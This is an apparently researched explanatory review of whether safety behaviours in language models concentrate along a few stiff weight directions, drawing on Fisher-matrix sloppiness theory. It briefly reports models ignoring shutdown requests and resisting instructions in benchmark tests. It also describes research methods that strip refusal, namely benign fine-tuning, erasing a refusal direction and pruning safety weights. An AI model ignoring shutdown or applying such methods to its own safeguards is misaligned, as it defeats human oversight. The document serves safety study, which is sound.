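# Do safety-relevant behaviours in neural networks lie along a few stiff directions?

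## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, and its output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers of chat models train them to refuse harmful requests, answer honestly and accept correction. Some of this training is easy to undo. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, on 100 harmless instructions with answers, and the share of harmful test requests it answered rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a similar model from Alibaba, the share rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. The training did less damage to the models' knowledge. On MMLU, a broad academic exam, the Qwen model lost only 4.6 points, though the Llama model lost a substantial 13.6.

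One proposed explanation is that refusal depends on a handful of combinations of weights, each so sensitive that an update meant for something else disrupts the behaviour. Physicists and biologists who study models with many parameters call such sensitive combinations stiff directions, and the many that hardly matter sloppy ones. If refusal, honesty and deference lie along a few stiff directions, that would partly explain the fragility. Judging the idea takes care with terms, because researchers often use one word for several different measurements.

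### Weights, activations and training

A network's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, but its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes from a particular text, change. The network cuts the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each token a vector, several thousand numbers long in a mid-sized model. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, adds the result of processing each token's vector separately. The running total of the initial vector and these additions is called the residual stream.

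A direction in weight space specifies how much each weight changes relative to the others. For example, one weight might rise by 0.3 while another falls by 0.1, and so on through billions of weights. Moving further along the direction multiplies all these changes by the same factor. An activation direction is defined in the same way, but for the few thousand numbers in the residual stream.

Developers first train a neural network to predict enormous amounts of text, which produces a base model. In alignment training, they then train this model on example answers, and often on judgements about which of two answers is better, until it follows instructions and declines harmful ones. The alignment update is the weights after this stage minus the weights before it. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, typically by someone who wants the model for tutoring or writing code, for example.

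Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, instead freezes each original matrix W and trains a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA of rank 16 trains about 131,000. The difference matters to the puzzle because when Guo and colleagues used LoRA on the same 100 examples, both models still answered fewer than 5% of the harmful requests.

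More data can overcome that protection. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. When asked how to rob a bank, the resulting model began to plan the heist, while a version fine-tuned on 1,600 school maths problems still refused. They made 138 fine-tuned models, most of them with LoRA, and the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of them.

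To say how much a change in weights changes behaviour, researchers usually compare output probabilities, and the standard yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

Here p and q are the probabilities that the old and the new model give to each possible output y. If the old model refuses a request with probability 0.99 and the new one with probability 0.5, the divergence is about 0.64 using natural logarithms. Swapping the two models gives 1.61, so the order matters. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, define loss of alignment as the drop in the log-probability that a model gives to ideal responses. They prove that this drop equals the average KL divergence if the original model was already perfect at the skill in question. For small changes, the Fisher information matrix converts a step in the weights into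 a KL divergence.

However, KL divergence can increase without a change in behaviour. A model that replaces "I can't help" with "I won't help" shows a large divergence but refuses just as often. A model whose probability of refusing falls from 99% to 60% will still refuse every time if it always picks the most likely reply.

### Refusal, honesty and deference as experiments measure them

To measure refusal, experimenters send a model a list of harmful requests and report the attack success rate, the share that the model answers instead of refusing. The term is used even when there is no attack. The rate depends heavily on what counts as an answer. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, count a success whenever the reply lacks stock refusal phrases, so a damaged model that produces gibberish scores as fully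 jailbroken. Guo and colleagues have another language model judge whether the reply is unsafe. Cao and colleagues use a still stricter test, in which judges sort replies into refusals, deflections, compliance and incoherent text, and only compliance counts as a success.

Honesty here means asserting what the model itself represents as true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures it by first giving the model a reason to say something false about a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and then asking about the same fact three times in neutral terms. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and the model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts them. Sincere mistakes and evasive replies do not count as lies. The models tested are now old, but the results show why honesty should be distinguished from accuracy. Across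 27 models, training compute correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and at −0.60 with honesty. The "belief" is still only a pattern of answers. Reading it from the activations would be a different measurement, and the two might disagree.

Deference is the least unified of the three behaviours. It often means yielding to a user's view, which many papers call sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures, among other things, how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure or mirrors the user's opinions on subjects such as politics. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, distinguish deference from capitulation. In one of their stories, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The experimenters write the model's first verdict for it, "wrong" or "acceptable", and the user then states an opinion. They define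 deference as the pull towards whichever verdict the user names, and capitulation as the extra tendency to drop the first verdict, compared with when the user makes a neutral remark. For the base model of OLMo-3 7B, before any alignment training, deference was 0.42 out of a maximum of 0.5.

A model that never changed its answers would score perfectly on tests of resistance to pressure, but it would be useless. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) therefore requires a model to keep its answers under pressure and also to change them when the evidence changes.

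Deference can also mean obeying instructions and accepting oversight. *OPIUM* (2026) defines corrigibility as willingness to accept correction, modification or shutdown, and measures it with multiple-choice questions. *The Pushback Paradox* (Bühler, Exler and colleagues, 2026) put twelve models in a game about marshmallows and told them to grab a smaller reward in one version and to hold back from a larger one in another. Seven models obeyed in both versions. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini nearly always resisted, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 held back when told to but declined to grab.

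Shutdown tests show a similar split. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserts a stop request into the record of an agent's work. When the agents could check the request's signature, seven recent models failed to stop in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. On one set of tasks without that check, Qwen 3.8 27B ignored 47.5% of genuine requests and all 32 fake ones that the experimenters hid in files, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored 4% of the genuine requests and obeyed 26 of the fakes. A direction that controls agreement with a user's opinions might well not affect any of these results.

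### Three claims in one

The idea that safety behaviours lie along a few stiff directions combines three separate claims. Concentration means that a few directions, out of very many, account for nearly all of a behaviour's sensitivity. Steepness means that a small step along those directions changes the behaviour a lot. Specificity means that such a step changes safety behaviour and nothing else. Concentration doesn't guarantee steepness, or the reverse, because concentration is a share of the total sensitivity and steepness is an absolute amount.

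In a hypothetical model with a million weight directions, only one affects refusal, and an ordinary fine-tune that happened to move the weights straight along it would lower the refusal rate from 99% to 98%. Refusal in this model is as concentrated as it could be, but accidental weight changes would hardly reduce it, because the one direction that matters is nearly flat.

If a small change along any of 200,000 directions in a model's weight space halves the refusal rate, the sensitivity is steep but not concentrated. Almost any fine-tune will then weaken refusal, and a developer who tried to protect every sensitive direction would leave the model much less room to learn.

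Concentration and steepness can also occur without specificity. Suppose refusal depends on a single steep direction that scales the output of the last layer. A short step along this direction removes refusal, but it also destroys the model's grammar and arithmetic, so finding it doesn't help someone who wants a capable model without safeguards.

Refusal could also consist of fifty thousand small contributions scattered through the network, each affecting only refusal. Refusal would then be specific, but it would involve many directions, none of them stiff. Removing all fifty thousand contributions would leave a fully capable model that never refuses.

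Published accounts differ on steepness. Springer and colleagues argue for both concentration and steepness. Guo and colleagues also find concentration, but in their measurements alignment training makes the slopes much gentler.

### Four ways to pick out a safety direction

Testing any of this on a real model requires somebody to say which directions to test. There are four main ways of choosing them.

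Springer and colleagues use the leading eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix computed on examples of the safety skill. These are the directions in which moving the weights from their current values changes the model's output probabilities fastest.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) looks for candidate directions in the alignment update, which is the change that alignment training makes to a model's weights. It applies singular value decomposition to the update for each weight matrix, splitting it into directions ranked by how much of the change each accounts for, and takes the top few as candidates. Because alignment training teaches much besides refusal, the paper repeats the analysis with an update from training on safe responses alone.

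The third way works on activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) average the residual stream over harmful prompts and subtract its average over harmless ones. They do this at every layer and at each chat-format token after the request, which gives many candidate directions. They keep the one that best switches refusal off when erased and on when added, while disturbing little else. Optimisation can also find such directions. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) combines the two methods, starting from a difference of averages and refining it by gradient steps.

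Wei and colleagues borrow scores from pruning, which deletes weights that a network can do without. SNIP multiplies a weight by the slope of the loss with respect to that weight and takes the absolute value, |w × ∂L/∂w|. This estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. Wanda multiplies the weight's size by the size of the activations that feed into it. Both scores rank single weights, so they produce a list of coordinates but don't specify how to combine them.

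A toy case with two independent weights shows why these methods can disagree. Suppose alignment training moved weight a by 10 and weight b by 0.1, and the Fisher sensitivity is 0.01 for a and 100 for b. The KL divergence is roughly half the sensitivity times the squared distance, so each weight contributes equally, at 0.5. Yet the alignment update points almost entirely along a, while the leading Fisher eigenvector points along b. If b is also very close to zero, its SNIP score is tiny, because deleting b means setting it to zero, which barely changes it.

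Activation directions are even further removed. A single one can involve an enormous number of weights. To stop a model from ever producing their refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues have to edit every matrix that writes to the residual stream. What a network registers can also differ from what it uses. Wei and colleagues trained a classifier on each attention head (one of the parallel units inside an attention step) of Llama-2-7B-chat, and more than half of the classifiers distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Yet removing the heads with the most accurate classifiers damaged refusal less than removing weights chosen by pruning scores, for the same loss of general ability.

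Cao and colleagues found the same gap by fitting classifiers to the activations of each aligned model and applying them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, harmful and harmless prompts stayed as far apart as before in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. A few tokens later, just before the answer begins, the separation had shrunk to a median of 0.38 of its original size in the models with weakened refusal. The choice of token can therefore determine whether the "safety direction" looks intact. The selection step that Arditi and colleagues use gives some protection against this problem, since it tests how each candidate direction affects behaviour.

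Changing the data can also change the result, even when the method stays the same. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, argue that a real safety region should stay the same whichever harmful prompts one uses to find it. They ran several methods on ten datasets each and divided the number of components that all ten runs selected by the number that at least one run selected. Most results fell between 0.28 and 0.72, and they dropped once the researchers removed components that also matter for ordinary prompts. When SNIP picked the top 1% of weights in Llama-2-7B-chat, the overlap was 0.29 before that removal and 0.18 after. This is low for anyone hoping to freeze a fixed set of weights, but ten random selections of 1% would have almost nothing in common, so the methods are detecting something real, though its boundaries are unclear.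 Li and colleagues compare each method only with itself, and the overlap between different methods could easily be lower.

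## Stiff and sloppy directions, and what networks show

The idea of a stiff direction comes from curve fitting. A researcher fits a model to data and wants to know how far the model's parameters can move before its predictions change noticeably. The calculation is the same for two parameters as for eight billion, but nobody can carry it out in full for eight billion.

### From a fitted model to its stiff directions

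Suppose a model turns parameters θ into a list of predictions y, such as the concentration of a protein at ten different times. Its Jacobian J is a table of slopes. The entry in row i and column j is ∂yᵢ/∂θⱼ, the rate at which prediction i changes as parameter j rises, so a small parameter change δ shifts the predictions by about Jδ. If every measurement carries independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the Fisher information matrix is

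F = JᵀJ

and a small change δ has the cost

½ δᵀFδ

which is half the squared distance that the predictions move. It also approximates the KL divergence between the old predictions and the new ones. Noisier measurements make two parameter settings harder to tell apart, so the general Gaussian formula, which *From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models* (2026) sets out, divides F by the noise variance.

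An eigenvector of F is a direction that F stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue λ is the factor by which F stretches it. A step of length r along it produces a change of ½λr². Directions with large eigenvalues are called stiff, and those with small eigenvalues are called sloppy.

A model with two predictions, θ₁ + θ₂ and 0.01(θ₁ − θ₂), shows the effect. The rows of its Jacobian are (1, 1) and (0.01, −0.01), so F has 1.0001 in both diagonal entries and 0.9999 in the other two. Its eigenvalues are 2, for the direction that raises both parameters equally, and 0.0002, for the direction that raises one and lowers the other equally. For a step δ of length 1, ½δᵀFδ is 1 in the stiff direction and 0.0001 in the sloppy one, a factor of 10,000. Because the diagonal entries are equal, a method that scores single weights would rank the two parameters as equally important and not detect this difference.

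A language model outputs probabilities, so it needs the general definition:

F = Σ p(y) g(y) g(y)ᵀ

Here g(y) is the gradient of log p(y), which lists how fast the log-probability of output y changes with each parameter. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) uses this matrix to measure the distance between parameter settings, which are close if their outputs are hard to tell apart.

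A hypothetical model with one parameter θ that refuses with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) has Fisher information p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the model refuses half the time and only 0.0099 when it refuses 99% of the time, so a small change in θ affects the model's behaviour much less when it almost always refuses. But ½ δᵀFδ approximates the KL divergence only for small steps δ. Moving θ from 4.6 to 0 lowers the refusal rate from 99% to 50%, and the true KL divergence is 0.64, while the approximation gives 0.10.

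That kind of error matters most in the sloppy directions. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues, 2007) points out that the quadratic term is small there by definition, so higher-order terms constrain the parameters. In its model of cell signalling, the quadratic method greatly overstated the uncertainty of one prediction. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) allows for directions in language models along which the loss rises only as the fourth power of the distance, u. The Fisher eigenvalue of such a direction is zero. If the loss is exactly u⁴, a step of 0.1 raises it by 0.0001 and a step of 3 raises it by 81.

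### How many directions are "a few"?

Systems biologists encountered this problem because they build models with dozens of unknown reaction rates. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues start from a model of growth-factor signalling in rat cells. An earlier team had fitted the model's 48 parameters to 68 data points. After the fit, the 95% confidence interval of every parameter spanned more than a factor of 50. The model still made tight predictions, and experiments confirmed some of them.

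They then computed the sensitivity spectrum of 17 published models of circadian rhythms, metabolism and signalling, which had between about ten and more than two hundred parameters. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, so a step in the sloppiest direction would have to be over a thousand times as long as a step in the stiffest to have the same effect. The eigenvalues were spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no gap separating important parameter combinations from unimportant ones.

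Not every model is sloppy. When Gutenkunst, Casey and their co-authors fitted a plane to data, the eigenvalues were all about the same size. But a sum of 48 decaying exponentials was extremely sloppy, because one decay rate can fall while others rise to compensate.

If there is no clear gap between large and small eigenvalues, the number of stiff directions depends on the cutoff. For example, if 48 eigenvalues are evenly spaced on a log scale across six powers of ten, each is about three quarters of the one before. The largest eight then make up 90% of the total and the largest sixteen make up 99%, and whether sixteen out of 48 counts as "a few" is subjective.

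The number of stiff directions also depends on the length of the step. If a direction counts as stiff when a step along it raises the loss by more than a fixed tolerance, then making the step ten times as long lowers the eigenvalue threshold a hundredfold, which adds about sixteen directions in this spectrum. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* uses a similar threshold for networks, counting directions as constrained if their curvature is above 1/(τr²), where r is the size of the displacement and τ is a factor that the experimenter chooses. A claim that some behaviour depends on five directions is therefore incomplete without either a share of the total or a step length and a tolerance.

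### Ribbons in the space of predictions

Quinn and colleagues interpret the even spacing geometrically. Each setting of a model's parameters gives a set of predictions, which can be plotted as a point with one axis per prediction. The points for all possible settings form a surface called the model manifold. For the model y(t) = e^(−θ₁t) + e^(−θ₂t), measured at three time points, the manifold is a curved two-dimensional sheet in three-dimensional space. The sheet has edges because a term vanishes as its decay rate grows without limit.

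A researcher measures a manifold's width by starting at the best fit and following a geodesic, the straightest available path, along one eigenvector in both directions until it reaches an edge. In the models that Quinn and colleagues review, these widths shrink by a roughly constant factor from each direction to the next. They call such a manifold a hyper-ribbon because it extends the proportions of a ribbon, which is much narrower than it is long and much thinner than it is wide, to many dimensions.

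For models fitted by least squares, there is a proof that the pattern follows from smoothness. Suppose the predictions over time follow a power series a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + …, where no coefficient is larger than 1 in size and t stays between −0.5 and 0.5. Dropping everything after the first ten terms changes each prediction by at most 0.5¹⁰/(1 − 0.5), or about 0.002. Ten coefficients can therefore match the predictions of even a thousand-parameter model to within 0.002, and the tenth coefficient has far less effect than the first. On this account, a model is sloppy because it lacks flexibility. However many parameters it has, its predictions are smooth curves, which can differ appreciably in only a limited number of ways.

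### What the spectrum depends on

An obvious objection is that the eigenvalues of F depend on the parameters' units. Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015) note in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* that switching a rate constant from hertz to kilohertz multiplies its row and its column of F by 1,000, although no prediction changes. Similarly, describing the model in the two-parameter example by φ₁ = θ₁ + θ₂ and φ₂ = 0.01(θ₁ − θ₂) turns F into the identity matrix, so neither direction is stiffer than the other.

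Freeborn (2023) gives a less contrived example in *Sloppy Models, Renormalization Group Realism, and the Success of Science*. A polynomial written as a sum of powers can be very sloppy, because high powers of a number between 0 and 1 have similar shapes and can largely replace one another. The same polynomial makes identical predictions when written as a sum of Legendre polynomials, but it need not be sloppy, because Legendre polynomials don't overlap in this way.

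The standard reply is to measure the manifold's widths, which are the same in any coordinates. A fix that needs less computation is to take logarithms of the parameters, so that F measures the effects of percentage changes. Transtrum and colleagues report that the square roots of F's eigenvalues then approximate the widths well. Logarithms suit reaction rates, which are positive, but a network's weights can be negative or zero.

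The objection is weaker for networks. A biologist's choice of units doesn't affect the cell, but fine-tuning takes steps in the actual weights, so a direction that is steep in those coordinates is steep for anyone fine-tuning the network. However, this makes the spectrum specific to the training method. LoRA, for example, adjusts the entries of two thin matrices, so its stiff directions may differ from those of full fine-tuning.

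Researchers also dispute whether data can determine a sloppy model's parameters. Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2014), in *Sloppy models can be identifiable*, argue that it can. All six of their example models were sloppy, but perfect data would determine every parameter, at least locally. In a chain of 14 reactions with 16 parameters, adding well-designed experiments shrank the average confidence interval to 4.7% and the widest to 10.5%, though the model stayed sloppy. Quinn and colleagues agree, noting that the standard model of the cosmic microwave background is sloppy even though astronomers have measured the background precisely enough to determine every parameter.

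The two sides can agree because sloppiness depends only on the ratios between eigenvalues. An experiment that halves the uncertainty in every direction multiplies every eigenvalue by four, which does not change their ratios. In the terms of the safety debate, sloppiness measures how concentrated sensitivity is in a few directions and does not measure how steep those directions are.

In the same chain of reactions, the spread of the eigenvalues depended heavily on which substances were measured. Chis and colleagues simulated several designs with 56 measurements each, keeping the model and its parameters the same. When all the measurements came from the first and last substances in the chain, the eigenvalues spanned about 20 powers of ten. Spreading the measurements over all fourteen substances cut this to about six. Likewise, a network's Fisher matrix could look far more concentrated when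 computed on a narrow set of prompts than on a varied one.

Even a correct stiff eigenvector is hard to interpret, because its largest entries don't necessarily identify the parameters that matter. Gutenkunst and colleagues found that the eigenvectors usually involved many parameters at once, and they explain that a stiff one can include arbitrary amounts of unimportant directions. For sloppy directions, Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimization and variability can coexist* that a gene network in the fly embryo has combinations of parameters that hardly affect its performance, but that this doesn't mean the fly could do without one of the genes. The space spanned by several stiff eigenvectors is usually more trustworthy than any one of them, so a list of "safety weights" read off a single eigenvector may be misleading.

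### Why trained networks are sloppy

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, attribute sloppiness in neural networks to the data and the task. Limited flexibility can't explain it, since a large enough network can fit almost anything, including random labels.

In one experiment, researchers trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The networks had many different designs and between 0.6 million and 50 million weights, and they were trained with different methods and settings. The researchers recorded the probabilities each network gave to every answer at points during training, then measured how far apart the predictions were for each pair of these snapshots. The space of possible predictions on problems like this has between a million and a hundred million dimensions, but two dimensions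 captured about 71% of the distances and 50 captured 98%. Very different networks followed nearly the same route through this space as they trained.

Those 50 dimensions describe predictions pooled over many networks and the whole of training, not directions in the weights of any one network. The result supports the idea that training explores little of what a network could do, but it doesn't show how many weight directions one behaviour needs.

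To explain the pattern, Mao and colleagues turn to linear models, where they can solve the equations. The errors r on the training examples change at each step by

r(t+1) = (I − αK) r(t)

where α is the step size, I the identity matrix and K the correlation matrix of the inputs. Along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the error by 1 − αλ. If the eigenvalues are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and the step size is 0.5, then after 100 steps the first error has vanished and 0.6% of the second remains. About 61% of the third remains, and 95% of the fourth. Training has in effect happened in two or three dimensions, although nothing stopped the model from using the fourth.

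Real data have the steep spectrum that this explanation requires. For CIFAR-10 pixels, Wikipedia text and bird recordings, the eigenvalues of the input correlations cover a very wide range and are spread nearly evenly on a logarithmic scale. The outcome also depends on the number of training steps, since more steps let training reach more dimensions, and on how large the weights required by the task are relative to the random initial weights.

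The proofs cover linear models and kernel machines, a closely related class. Extending them to deep networks relies on the networks' close resemblance to these models. When Mao and colleagues computed the main dimensions from linear models alone, the deep networks' predictions fitted into them with only a moderate loss. Nobody has shown the same for a large language model in alignment training. The account still suggests another explanation for any finding that refusal is concentrated in a few directions. Harmful requests resemble one another, and refusals resemble one another even more, so a few directions might dominate simply because the examples are alike.

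### Steep directions and progress in training

Studies of networks more often use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. When the loss is the negative log-probability of the correct answer, as it usually is, the Hessian is the Fisher matrix plus a term that depends on the model's remaining errors and on how its outputs curve as the weights change. Because of this term, the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, which the Fisher matrix can't.

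Image classifiers often have a gap between large and small eigenvalues, which the biological models lack. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) describes spectra with a few large eigenvalues, about as many as there are categories, above a mass of small ones. The space spanned by the top eigenvectors changed little after early training, even when the individual eigenvectors rotated within it. *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix* (Liao and Kyrillidis, 2026) refines the count to the number of categories minus one. In two small networks with ten categories, a nine-dimensional space was stable, and averaging the gradient over each category and subtracting the overall average gave almost the same space. A third network, which used batch normalisation (a rescaling of activations during training), had no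 clear gap, and its top subspace didn't settle.

These classifiers have nine stiff directions because their task has ten possible answers. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so the same rule would give it many more. Refusal might have a single stiff direction, since it is a choice between two options, but that is a guess based on experiments with digits and photographs.

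Gur-Ari and colleagues also found that the gradient, which sets the direction of each training step, soon lay almost entirely in the top subspace. They inferred that learning might happen mostly there. If nearly all of the gradient lies in ten dimensions, discarding the rest of it should hardly slow training, provided the steps are small enough.

Later experiments contradicted this. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (Zakarin and Singh, 2025) describes a test by Song and colleagues, who trained a network normally for a while and then kept only the part of each step inside the top subspace. The loss stopped falling. When they instead kept only the part outside it, a tiny remainder of the gradient, the loss fell as it would have in normal training.

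A loss with two parameters, ½(100x² + y²), shows how this can happen. Suppose gradient descent starts at x = 1 and y = 10, with a step size of 0.02. The gradient is 100 along x and 10 along y, so 99% of its squared length lies along x, the steep direction. But each step only flips x between 1 and −1, so the loss along x stays at 50. Meanwhile y shrinks by 2% a step, and after 100 steps its contribution to the loss has fallen from 50 to 0.9. All the learning is therefore along y, even though the gradient lies almost entirely along x.

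The toy case depends on a step size that is too large for the steep direction but suits the flat one. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) reaches a similar explanation by analysing which step sizes lower the loss in each subspace. Song and colleagues emphasise the noise from training on small random batches. The two accounts are compatible, because noise also pushes the weights up the steep walls, and most of each step then goes toward bringing them back down.

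The steep directions still matter for training, though. When Zakarin and Singh removed them, the loss often fell faster at first, but at larger step sizes training tended to become unstable because the top eigenvalues kept growing. The steep directions also contributed some progress very early in training, since a run restricted to them from step 30 improved until about step 50. These experiments used small networks and subsets of 5,000 images, so the details may not apply to language models.

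The dispute matters for safety because training may have built a behaviour by moving a long way through flat directions, even if the behaviour is most sensitive along a few stiff ones. Each step would have changed little, but the changes would have added up. Further training could undo the behaviour in the same way, and a safeguard that blocked only the stiffest directions would not prevent this.

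### Estimating a matrix too large to store

The Fisher matrix has one row and one column for every weight, so a single 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix gives it about 280 trillion entries. *Learning in the Fisher Subspace* (2026) puts the total for large language models at 10¹⁸ to 10²². Nobody can store a matrix that large, so every published spectrum for a large model uses some shortcut.

One shortcut never writes the matrix down. To multiply the Hessian by a vector v, it is enough to compute the gradient twice, a small distance ε to either side of the current weights:

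Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε

The Lanczos algorithm repeats such multiplications, starting from a random vector, and builds a small matrix whose eigenvalues approximate the most extreme eigenvalues of H. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) used it on OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. They believe this is the first spectral estimate for a language model of that size.

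The estimate is rough because it used only ten Lanczos steps, on 64-token passages from Wikipedia. Ten steps from one starting vector yield at most ten approximate eigenvalues for a matrix with 120 billion rows, which is too few to settle how many stiff directions the model has. The spectrum included extremely large negative eigenvalues, which means the loss on this text curves sharply downwards in some directions. A Fisher matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the Hessian and the Fisher matrix must differ a good deal here. Granziol and Juarev call the plot "only indicative", because they don't know what OpenAI trained the model on and lacked the resources to repeat the test with different amounts of data.

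Their tests on a much smaller model, Pythia-160M, show that the method can easily go wrong depending on the choice of ε. With ε between 0.0001 and 0.001, a few large eigenvalues were clearly separate from the rest. With ε at 0.00001 or 0.01, these large eigenvalues disappeared and the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. Using 30 times as much data made no meaningful difference.

A more common shortcut is to keep only the blocks along the matrix's diagonal, usually one per layer or per weight matrix, and treat all other entries as zero. Many methods also approximate each block by a Kronecker product, which builds a large matrix from two much smaller ones. For the 4,096 by 4,096 example, the two factors hold about 34 million entries instead of 280 trillion.

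Granziol and Juarev tested how much is lost by using only each layer's block of the Hessian, which leaves out interactions between layers. They multiplied a random vector by the full Hessian and compared the result with what each layer's block gave alone. For a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, the average relative error was 0.94, hardly better than replacing every block with zeros. For a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model, the error was 1.21, and the two results pointed in unrelated directions. The test is harsh because a random vector spreads over all the layers, and the contributions of 27 other layers can swamp that of one. The steepest directions within a layer could therefore still be right. But the errors show that layers interact strongly, and a method that treats each layer separately would miss a stiff direction that runs through several of them.

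Researchers can also estimate F from a limited number of examples. Each example contributes one gradient g, and the estimate is the average of the products g gᵀ. With N gradients, its nonzero eigenvalues equal those of the N by N matrix of dot products between the gradients, divided by N, so 100 examples need only a 100 by 100 matrix. If the gradients take up too much memory, multiplying each one by the same random matrix can compress it from billions of numbers to a few thousand while roughly preserving lengths and angles.

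A matrix estimated from N gradients has rank at most N. With 100 examples, it has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so 100 directions would account for all the estimated sensitivity in any network. The useful evidence is how fast the eigenvalues fall within those 100. Unrelated gradients would be nearly at right angles, and if they were also equal in length, the eigenvalues would be almost equal.

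The number of examples needed depends on the purpose. *Information Guided Regularization for Fine-tuning Language Models* (2024) found that 1% to 5% of the training data gave reliable Fisher estimates for BERT, an early language model. The sample it then used, WikiText-103, was about 4% of BERT's training text but still contained about 100 million tokens. The check also looked at whether the same individual weights ranked highest, which is an easier test than recovering the same eigenvectors.

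The last shortcut avoids sampling outputs from the model. The true Fisher matrix averages over answers drawn from the model's own probabilities, while the empirical Fisher, as *Complete-SVD* (2026) defines it, uses the answer in the dataset. The two matrices can differ enormously, so the empirical Fisher is not just a noisy version of the true Fisher, despite the similar names.

In the one-parameter refusal model, the true Fisher information is p(1 − p). If every example in the dataset is a refusal, the empirical version is (1 − p)². Both equal 0.25 at p = 0.5. At p = 0.99 the true value is 0.0099 and the empirical one is 0.0001, 99 times smaller, and at p = 0.9999 the empirical value is 9,999 times smaller. The empirical Fisher shrinks towards zero as the fit improves, because a model that already gives the recorded answer has almost no gradient. If a researcher computes it on harmful prompts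 paired with refusals, a model that refuses reliably will look insensitive partly because it already fits those examples well. Comparing this result with the same measure on general text, which no model predicts nearly as well, would exaggerate the difference in sensitivity.

Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, argue that the empirical Fisher doesn't in general capture curvature, and that the conditions under which it would match the true Fisher are unlikely to hold in practice. *Information Guided Regularization for Fine-tuning Language Models* instead treats the empirical Fisher of a fully trained model as approximately equal to the Hessian. The refusal example supports Kunstner and colleagues on the size of the eigenvalues, but the empirical Fisher may be more accurate about the directions. In the two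 networks with a clear gap, Liao and Kyrillidis found that the top nine dimensions of the Hessian almost coincided with those of the gradient covariance, which is the empirical Fisher with the average gradient removed. An experimenter who relies on the empirical Fisher could therefore find the right stiff directions but misjudge how steep they are by orders of magnitude.

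## How concentrated refusal is in the weights

Guo and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix of a language model on refusals and on science questions, then compared the two spectra. Older experiments deleted parts of a network until it stopped refusing, and a more recent experiment repaired damaged models with a small correction. The resulting numbers are all small, but they measure different things.

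### A Fisher matrix for refusals

Guo and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already refuses most harmful requests, and gave it further safety training on about 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The resulting aligned model answered none of the harmful test requests. After they fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, it answered 59.6% of those test requests. For comparison, they trained another copy on SciQ, a collection of science questions, and then fine-tuned that copy too.

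For each weight matrix, one empirical Fisher matrix was computed from 100 harmful prompts in the safety training set, each paired with its recorded refusal, and another from 100 science questions, each paired with its correct answer.

In the released model, the eigenvalue spectrum fell more steeply for refusals than for science. The top direction accounted for 0.491 of the sum of the 64 largest eigenvalues for refusals and 0.271 for science. The top five directions together accounted for 0.657 for refusals and 0.516 for science. The gap was widest near the output, where the top direction's share in one layer was 0.718 for refusals and 0.223 for science. Counting the eigenvalues above a cutoff gave an estimated rank of 8 for refusals and 11 for science.

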